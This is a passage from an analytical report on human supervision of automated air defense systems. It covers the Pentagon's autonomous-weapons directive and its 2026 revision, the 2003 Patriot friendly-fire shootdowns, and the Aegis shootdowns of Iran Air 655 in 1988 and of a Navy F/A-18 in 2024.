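- It defends a base with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

The exemption explicitly covers networked defense, in which the weapon may be some distance from what it protects, and this fits IBCS well. It also seems broad enough to cover a battery that stays in automatic mode all day, since even one ballistic missile is time-critical. The word "materiel" does not exclude crewed aircraft, because a fighter jet is equipment even with a pilot inside.

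Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still meet the requirements for human judgment, realistic testing, operator training and legal review. Officials have to document why a weapon qualifies, and a commander needs specific approval to use it in another way. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. This may be the directive's most useful sentence for air defense, because a crew that is unsure of the mode cannot know what the system will do if they don't act.

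There are good reasons for the exemption. A ship that had to wait for approval of each shot might not survive, and defensive systems have a narrower task than weapons that search for targets. But the exemption depends on effective supervision by the operator, which Hawley doubts. Patriot was under a similar requirement for "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, and he found that it had little effect because nobody had clearly defined it. Developers and users could claim to meet it by having "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

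Human rights groups object more broadly. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The 2023 text was still in force at the time. The yearly review is meant to keep up with AI capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline for the update fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. As of early December, there was no reliable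 public report that the Pentagon had issued the new version.

The update aims in part to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the memorandum as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He named friendly fire as one danger.

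A lighter senior review would change little for Patriot and Aegis, which are already exempt from it. Weaker testing rules would matter more, because both systems regularly receive software upgrades, and the 2023 directive requires the services to retest changes so that safety features don't degrade. Hawley's reports of repeated mistakes in upgrade tests suggest that this testing finds real problems.

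Commentators have also asked for clearer definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the interchangeable use of "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous", and calls for the update to define the terms more precisely. CSIS would go further and treat a whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That definition would probably fit IBCS, which has no missiles of its own but may select which missile to fire.

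Congress may write some of the policy into law. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that repeats the "appropriate levels of human judgment" wording, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement.

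A smaller provision in the draft, which would create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, might do more for air defense. With such a record in 1991, the Army would have had more than anecdotes about its close calls when it decided how far to trust automatic mode. The committee also gives a larger role to DOT&E, the operational test office, in the same year the Pentagon proposed cutting its budget by two thirds.

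### Automatic firing in the Red Sea and the 2026 Iran war

Public evidence does not reliably show which modes US crews used in either campaign. Navy officers describe sailors checking tracks in the Red Sea and captains with seconds to decide whether to shoot. This suggests that people ordered many of the shots, as they would under Auto SM. But a captain deciding whether to veto an automatic shot also has only seconds, and might describe it in the same words.

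Whether Patriot crews used automatic mode in the 2026 war is mainly a matter of inference. Iran fired many ballistic missiles, and if Hawley is right that semi-automatic mode cannot cope with them, crews probably used automatic mode for at least some. But his argument dates from 2017, and later software may have made semi-automatic mode faster. Published totals of intercepted missiles don't separate interceptions that a soldier approved from those that a soldier merely did not stop. The loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait is not evidence of automatic firing either, if a fighter pilot shot them down.

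Engagement logs could settle the matter if they recorded the mode and the time of each human action. The Senate draft would require systems to keep some of this information, but the military could classify it.

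## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar.

Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, so a crew that recognized a track as an aircraft could assume it was friendly. This did not protect the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the screen showed each of them as a missile.

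### The Tornado

On the night of March 22, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were in the second one. They had just begun their descent and were at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed them both.

The best public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries.

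The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and displayed it as one heading straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track now met all the criteria, and the crew fired in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed.

The trouble began with the criteria Patriot's software used to classify a target as an anti-radiation missile. They covered such missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a bomber coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

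Identification and its backups then failed too. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the flight, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

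McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis, examines the case one level of command at a time. He argues that the radio relay was too slow for checking a single track in the last minute, but that the battalion could have used it earlier to send narrower criteria for the crew to enter by hand. He also asks why nobody noticed during the mission that the Tornado was not answering queries, since air traffic controllers routinely send them. McCarthy relies mainly on the British summary, so he adds arguments but few new facts. His arguments suggest, however, that the best chances to save the Tornado came well before the track appeared on the crew's screen.

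It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The board gave a figure of about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gave less than 10 seconds. Neither source defines its figure, but the minute may run from when the track first appeared to the last useful moment to fire, and the 10 seconds from when the software labeled it a missile. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believed a missile was seconds away had a strong reason not to wait, and the Army had trained it to engage early.

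Early stories blamed the dead airmen. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had traveled with another Patriot battery, reports in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that the battery first heard that the airmen were at fault. Published accounts then claimed that the airmen had not switched on their IFF. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* relayed a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The board rejected the IFF claim and found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures for its return. The people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries.

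The US and British governments explained the loss differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", without negligence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British view is more convincing, because IFF equipment fails often enough that a safe procedure has to allow for it. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises.

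The crew seems to have approved this shot rather than failed to stop it, since they launched the missile, according to the British summary. Public accounts do not give the engagement mode. Nothing suggests that the pairing was bad. The software and the crew picked a launcher and an interceptor that could hit the track, and the interceptor hit it.

### The F-16

Two days later, a US F-16 pilot about 30 miles south of Najaf got a warning that a ground radar had locked onto the aircraft. The pilot took the radar for an Iraqi missile site and fired a radar-seeking missile at it, damaging a Patriot radar but hurting nobody, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In an account in the AI Incident Database, Riggs, who was there, recalls a white flash and everyone thinking Iraqi mortars were hitting them.

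Much less is public about what happened at the battery. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while taking cover, and that the system had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to supervise the system or stop a launch. But the article appeared in July 2003, before any investigation had reported, and gives no source for the claim. The Los Angeles Times described the radar lock as preparation for firing. The cockpit warning alone does not prove that, because Patriot's radar also tracks aircraft the crew does not intend to attack.

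On March 22, a Patriot crew fired at a friendly aircraft that it mistook for an anti-radiation missile. Two days later, a friendly aircraft hit a Patriot battery with an anti-radiation missile. Both sides probably made an identification error. The pilot knew a radar was pointing at the aircraft, but not whose radar it was. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing".

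### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley wrote in 2017 that commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers brought to ready |
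|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing can launch | Nothing launches until a person approves |
| Automatic | Nothing can launch | The system fires at any track that meets its conditions |

While the launchers are on standby, nothing launches in either mode when a track appears. The modes differ only once someone orders the launchers to be made ready. In semi-automatic mode that order just prepares the launchers to fire, but in automatic mode it also approves every engagement whose conditions the tracks already meet.

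Shortly after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a bombing mission. Patriot batteries near Karbala were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division, which was advancing on Baghdad. Intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads. White knew about the Tornado, and in his last email to his mother he wrote about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

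Two batteries then reported an incoming ballistic missile to their battalion's control station. According to Riggs, who had left the unit by then and relied on unnamed sources, their screens showed a track with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on Echo, one of the two batteries. He writes that it did not look like any of the false tracks the soldiers had seen before. By his account, the battalion's display also showed the missile, along with a second track that the system marked as unknown.

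The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired two interceptors. Echo's crew could have opened a page of data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the launcher fired before anyone checked it.

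White radioed that he could see two missiles launch, and tried to evade them. They destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds. In the shelter, the screen wrongly showed that the interceptors had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the crew celebrated.

Accounts differ on what the track was. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that there was no real object and that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a false track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In the 2017 account, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none and steered toward the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Riggs's sources partly support the 2007 account, because they say that the track of White's wingman also changed from "unknown" to "ballistic missile".

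The difference affects what could have prevented the shootdown. If the system misclassified the aircraft, a good IFF reply or a speed check might have saved White. If the track was a phantom, the system could have had a separate, correctly labeled track for the F/A-18 and still fired. The question will probably stay open because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

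Requiring two radars to report the same missile before the system can fire might not have prevented this shootdown either. Two batteries and a command center all made the same mistake, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If interference between the radars caused the track, their reports were not independent.

Alpha, a battery about 100 miles to the south, held its fire. Its screen also showed White's wingman as a ballistic missile, and it had orders to launch. Its officers had more time because they were farther back, and they waited while they checked the flight data. The wingman returned safely.

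The failure began in the radar tracking or the classification, but the launch came from a failure of command, because the director did not know what the order would do. On the public evidence, the director thought the order approved no engagements, when it approved a whole class of them. This differs from approving a particular shot or failing to stop one.

Standby was an understandable wartime improvisation, and it may have worked on other days. Riggs reports that on the day after White's death, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its battalion. The battery had the authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The soldiers later believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. Still, semi-automatic mode would have given commanders a second look without turning a routine readiness order into an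 order to fire. It would have added some delay, but so did bringing the launchers out of standby.

### Whether the tactical director should have aborted

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for not terminating the engagement. The board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to justify an abort. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

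The full findings are classified, so outsiders cannot check what evidence the board meant. Hawley's case on timing is stronger, though. The director had to notice a launch that the order was not supposed to cause, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and get an abort to the crew that controlled the interceptors. If White's radio call came soon after the launch, the director had perhaps 10 seconds to do all of this.

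The order to make the launchers ready is easier to criticize than the failure to abort. Central Command's public summary found that soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status", but gave no details. If those procedures required checking the track's speed or the battery's mode, the director skipped a step that could have saved White. Alpha's officers made such a check, although they had more time.

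Investigators cleared the Tornado's attackers, who had meant to fire, while the Army board wanted to punish an officer who had not meant to. These outcomes are consistent only if the standard was whether people had followed procedure. Hawley's deeper objection is to that standard, because it blames the last person to act after many years of decisions by designers, testers and trainers.

### Two out of eleven

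US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, according to Hawley. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18% that the Army called unacceptable.

Three such deaths in a month were reason enough to investigate, but the percentage is a poor estimate of the underlying error rate. With two errors in 11 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Even that range assumes 11 independent engagements under the same conditions, but the units had changed how they used their launchers between the two errors.

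The rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and crews had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%. The Defense Science Board counts 41,000 coalition sorties, so the two mistakes also amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. A commander deciding whether to trust a launch cares about the rate per engagement, while a pilot about to take off cares about the rate per sortie.

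Patriot did not fire again in that war, so there was no later record to show whether the Army had fixed the problem. Even 11 more engagements without fratricide would not have shown that it had, because a true rate still at 18% would produce that result 11% of the time.

### What the Defense Science Board and the Army laboratory concluded

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance and judged its missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of the engagements certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused any damage. Any reform that slowed the crews down would put some of this success at risk.

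The board found three shortfalls behind the friendly fire. The first was in Mode 4 IFF, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix a problem so often seen in exercises. The second was poor data sharing between Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar planes, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's largely automatic operation, which a heavy missile attack would require, but almost everything in the air was friendly. The board wanted more operator control, with matching changes to software, displays and training.

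The board's emphasis on IFF fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. No public evidence shows that White's transponder failed, and even a perfect transponder might have made no difference if the track was a phantom.

The Army Research Laboratory studied how air defense had reached the point where the incidents were almost inevitable. General Vane, whose email about boredom and panic had started the inquiry, wanted an answer to that question rather than another reconstruction of the incidents. In the summer and fall of 2004, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

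The team's causal model starts with "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators. Nobody worked out exactly what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Drill-based training and inexperienced crews worsened the problem. The model ends with automation bias.

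Hawley also blames his own profession, the Army's human factors specialists, for continuing to assess Patriot as if people still operated it by hand. They mainly checked controls and symbols and asked users for their opinions. When tests revealed human errors, officials usually called them training problems to fix later, then rarely fixed them. The Army relied on operators to make up for the known weakness in classification but had never tested whether they could.

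This is probably the project's most important finding, because the Army could have measured the problem before the war. The causal model as a whole is harder to judge, because the team built it backward from two incidents and did not compare the crews that fired with those that held back. Alpha's officers came from the same Army culture, yet they refused an order to launch until they had checked the data. Culture and training made the errors more likely, but time and position also mattered.

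"Blind faith" in the machine also describes the F/A-18 case poorly, because the soldiers around Echo had been arguing about false tracks for weeks. Before the invasion, Riggs watched the crew of a control center prepare for a missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's maker, shouted at them not to shoot. Soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks even earlier, but according to an internal Army briefing, this news never reached the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks in the simulator. Units adopted standby because they distrusted the system, but the tactical director then lost track of its mode, which more skepticism alone would not have prevented.

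### What the Army changed

The Air Force acted first by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, but this did not address problems with the software or the crews. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check with every aircraft after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was already carrying out these and the board's other recommendations.

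*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a software change called Weapon Safe that replaced the use of standby. When Weapon Safe is on, the launchers can stay ready, but operators have to consent explicitly to each engagement, so an order to prepare the launchers would no longer release a missile. Of all the remedies, this one most directly addresses what went wrong on April 2, but it also loses the time that automatic mode saves.

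The Army also added a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, to the Patriot battalion, modeling it roughly on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. It considered moving the decision to fire there, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer run engagements on their own. More people with a wider view might well have questioned the Tornado track, but they would have had between 10 seconds and a minute to do so, and the battery involved had no link to them.

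Training changed the least. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course in which expert operators coached crews through hard cases, and it produced good results when a Patriot unit tried it. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the new teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

### What later tests found

Patriot's next major software upgrade, PDB-6, was meant to fix many of the faults seen in Iraq. The Army tested it from August 2006 into early 2007. Hawley's team observed the test and reported that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". These conditions included dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks, and lost network connections. Hawley gives no count, so nobody can compare the rate with the 18% from the war. The test unit had also not reached its training goals,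 so it is hard to separate software faults from poor preparation. Even so, these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the upgrade to Army units.

DOT&E's fiscal 2007 entry on the system, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, reports that Patriot had become markedly better at working with other air defense systems since 2002. But the upgrade increased some operators' workload, and some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

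The test was also a poor check on the errors of 2003. The Army had only one flight simulator for it and could test only one battery at a time, so it could not properly evaluate a whole battalion, and the order that led to White's death had come from battalion level. In its fiscal 2006 entry, DOT&E asked the Army to make its simulators model IFF, but a year later the Army had still not done so. The Army had also not flown a required test against a realistic anti-radiation missile. In fiscal 2017, 14 years after Patriot mistook a Tornado for such a missile, DOT&E was still recommending a flight test against one.

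Later upgrades drew the same criticism of training. In fiscal 2010, DOT&E found that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training. In 2015, DOT&E called the training inadequate for complex engagements, and in 2017 it repeated this about the next version, PDB-8. Four major tests in a row had now produced the same finding. They show that the Army had not solved a problem its own board of inquiry had bluntly identified, though not that crews in the field would shoot down another friendly aircraft.

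The equipment probably improved more than the training. PDB-8 was supposed to reduce false tracks and improve Patriot's use of Mode 5, a newer form of IFF. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E rated PDB-8 at least as effective as the previous version, but also found new problems in how the system and its operators worked together. The details are in a classified report, so the public cannot tell whether false tracks became rarer.

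Hawley was less optimistic in 2017 than he had been when he started. Despite the Army's reforms, he placed Patriot in a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation is not reliable enough to run alone and people are not good enough at stepping in when it fails. He expected it to stay there for the foreseeable future, and he was no longer sure what adequate training for the job would be. This is the judgment of one expert with a long-held position, but the test office's findings on training are consistent with it.

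The Army has since begun to connect Patriot batteries through IBCS. A shared air picture would have given the battery that shot down the Tornado a second source of information about the track, which was what it most lacked. It might not have saved White, because the battalion and two of its batteries already agreed on the same wrong picture.

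## The Aegis shootdowns of 1988 and 2024

In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. In both cases the captain decided to fire. In 1988 Aegis had measured the airliner's flight correctly, but the crew misreported it. In 2024 the crew's tactical picture was faulty, but the strike group had enough other information that it could have prevented the launch.

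### Seven minutes near the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of July 3, 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The Airbus climbed steadily, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway and answered IFF queries with a civilian code. The *Vincennes* was almost under the middle of that airway, in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats.

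The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Fogarty had the ship's Aegis tapes, which recorded the radar's measurements and the buttons most operators pressed, but nothing from the consoles of the captain and his closest advisers.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | What the crew did or reported |
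|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | Marks the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Announces a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Asks headquarters for permission to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Has permission, but the captain waits |
| 06:53:45 | 15 | about 11,500 ft | Starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 ft | The captain turns the firing key |
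| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Launches the first of two missiles |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The airliner was labeled an F-14 because the ship was checking for IFF replies at the wrong distance. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The equipment did not update the distance as the selected track moved, so it kept checking for replies from the airfield while the airliner flew away. Signals were carrying unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground probably replied with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced the F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuits, and most people in the room accepted the identification, although Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

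The crew had already marked the track "assumed enemy" because the force's standing orders required that label for everything that took off from Iran. It was therefore up to the crew to find evidence that the airliner was not hostile.

Captain Will Rogers first heard about the track 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he turned the firing key, and he spent most of that time dealing with the speedboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and loose equipment fell off the desks. One officer stood up and called out that the track was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Rogers let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar signals from it.

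The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose console showed the aircraft climbing, then began saying repeatedly over an internal circuit that it was descending and speeding up, and was yelling by the end. The captain's adviser on air warfare passed this on without checking the readout on the console directly in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the adviser told investigators. Rogers turned the key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

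After the shootdown, the ship's crew reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, but the tapes show that it was climbing through 12,950 feet at 385 knots when the crew fired.

### Where the descent came from

Fogarty could not fully explain the false reports. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously bends the evidence to fit it. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 would dive. The theory explains why the errors were all in the same direction, but it is very hard to test afterwards.

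There are also more mundane explanations. Fogarty allowed that the coordinator might have read out only the range, which was falling, and that listeners mistook it for the altitude. The figure of 7,800 feet probably came from a real reading. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it, and at least one sailor seems to have remembered the reading as earlier than it was.

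The speed that the *Vincennes* reported for the airliner may have come from another aircraft. The ship first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had given it. At 06:51 a British warship used 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away. A minute later, someone on the *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds. The jet was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the ship later reported for the airliner.

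Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link because no second aircraft shared the number 4131 during the relevant period, but someone could still have asked about the old number, 4474. Even so, the match could be a coincidence, and it would explain only the speed.

### What Rogers approved

The crew carried out this engagement by hand, one step at a time. The officer coordinating the ship's air defense pressed "engage" several times without first choosing a weapon, and each time the console displayed "select weapon". Meanwhile, the missile system supervisor asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missile, but was refused because the coordinating officer had not finished the authorization. The coordinating officer pressed the correct button, "Standard Missile", three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

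A person therefore chose the pairing, and it was a good one for hitting an aircraft at that range. The fumbling delayed the shot but gave no one a reason to reconsider it. Extra steps in a launch procedure help only if at least one requires someone to recheck the evidence, and these steps concerned only the weapon.

### Criticism of the 1988 investigation

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available, and that nobody on the ship had been negligent. Two senior officers reviewed the findings and agreed, but disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and this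 one was flying straight at the ship during a battle and ignoring radio warnings. Crowe also thought that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

Crowe is fairly convincing on the label but less so on the altitude. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft means no harm, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The captain of the *Sides* noted that the same aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. The *Sides* was in an easier position, though, because it was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

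The radio silence was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The pilot was busy with the climb and air traffic control, and probably was not listening to the civilian distress frequency. Some warnings went out on a military frequency and addressed an "Iranian fighter". Fogarty found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Critics also questioned the investigation's independence because Fogarty worked on the staff of Central Command, and a commander under Central Command had approved the shot. John Buche, then a State Department official, later described the government as in "full damage-control mode" in an interview published by ADST, which collects diplomats' oral histories. But Fogarty's findings contradicted what Crowe had first told the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that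 Crowe had been wrong to say the airliner was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour.

In 1992 the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles accused the Navy in *Newsweek* of a cover-up, partly because the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. The version of Fogarty's report declassified since then includes one sentence placing the ship there. Crowe denied a cover-up before Congress and argued that the ship had a right to defend itself in those waters. The ship's position does little to explain why the crew misread the track, but is more relevant to whether the ship should have been in the fight that took up the captain's attention.

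Another complaint was that the investigation blamed people and cleared the machine, which is how Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summed up the leaked findings. Fogarty wrote that Aegis had worked as designed. Part of that design was poor, though. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude in real time, and the IFF equipment made it easy to attribute one aircraft's reply to another. Fogarty recommended looking at changes to both. After seeing a mock-up, Crowe wanted vital data on the captain's main screen so that the captain would not have to look back and forth between displays.

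A 1992 thesis, hosted by The Black Vault, disputes the emphasis on stress and examines causes in the organization and its context instead. Fogarty's own findings partly support this approach. Rogers had moved the ship's best air warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer running the air defense team. Crist thought this removed a second check on the team's reports. The voice circuit was also so crowded that it worked badly.

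The Navy disciplined nobody. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered Crist to withdraw the one administrative censure in the case, according to a memo in the US Department of Defense file. Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty also called for research on how stress affects Aegis crews, and the Navy later paid for much of it.

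### The night of the *Gettysburg*

The *Gettysburg* commanded air defense for the strike group of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Shortly before midnight GMT on December 21, 2024 (early on December 22 in the Red Sea), F/A-18s were returning to the carrier after the group's first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

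Within about a minute, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired an SM-2 interceptor at each of two friendly jets it had mistaken for cruise missiles. The first crew watched the interceptor climb and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and a rescue team recovered both. The second crew switched on their afterburners, and the interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

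The Navy released its 152-page investigation on December 4, 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* is the longest public account of the causes. Air Force Times gives the best timeline.

The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning the strikes that it would have to monitor by radar. The carrier's air wing wrote an air defense briefing for the night, but not every unit received it, and the air defense commander had not fully approved it. When the Houthis responded early, the group reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to object.

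Link 16, the data link through which jets report their position and identity, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had several intermittent faults, sometimes showing old data and sometimes failing to show friendly replies in the encrypted Mode 5. A new watch had taken over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and nobody had told it about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).

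The cruiser's helicopter was landing around the same time, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage and restored it only shortly before the launches. The carrier's airborne radar plane was also having radar problems. Some people on the *Gettysburg* thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown".

### What a missing IFF reply was worth

The hidden IFF fault did more harm than a known one would have, because the watch team treated a missing reply as evidence of a missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working system displays a friendly jet's reply 98% of the time. A missile never replies, so a missing reply is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault hides half the friendly replies, it is only about twice as likely.

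Suppose also that ten friendly jets approach the ship for every missile. An operator who believes that the IFF works should put the chance that a silent track is a missile at 83%, while one who sees the same screen but knows about the fault should put it at 17%.

The belief that every jet had landed made this worse. If no friendly aircraft are still in the air, almost any unknown track is an enemy, whether or not the IFF equipment works. An accurate list of the jets that had landed would have helped more that night than another sensor.

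### Calls that came too late

Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge the cruiser forcefully, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

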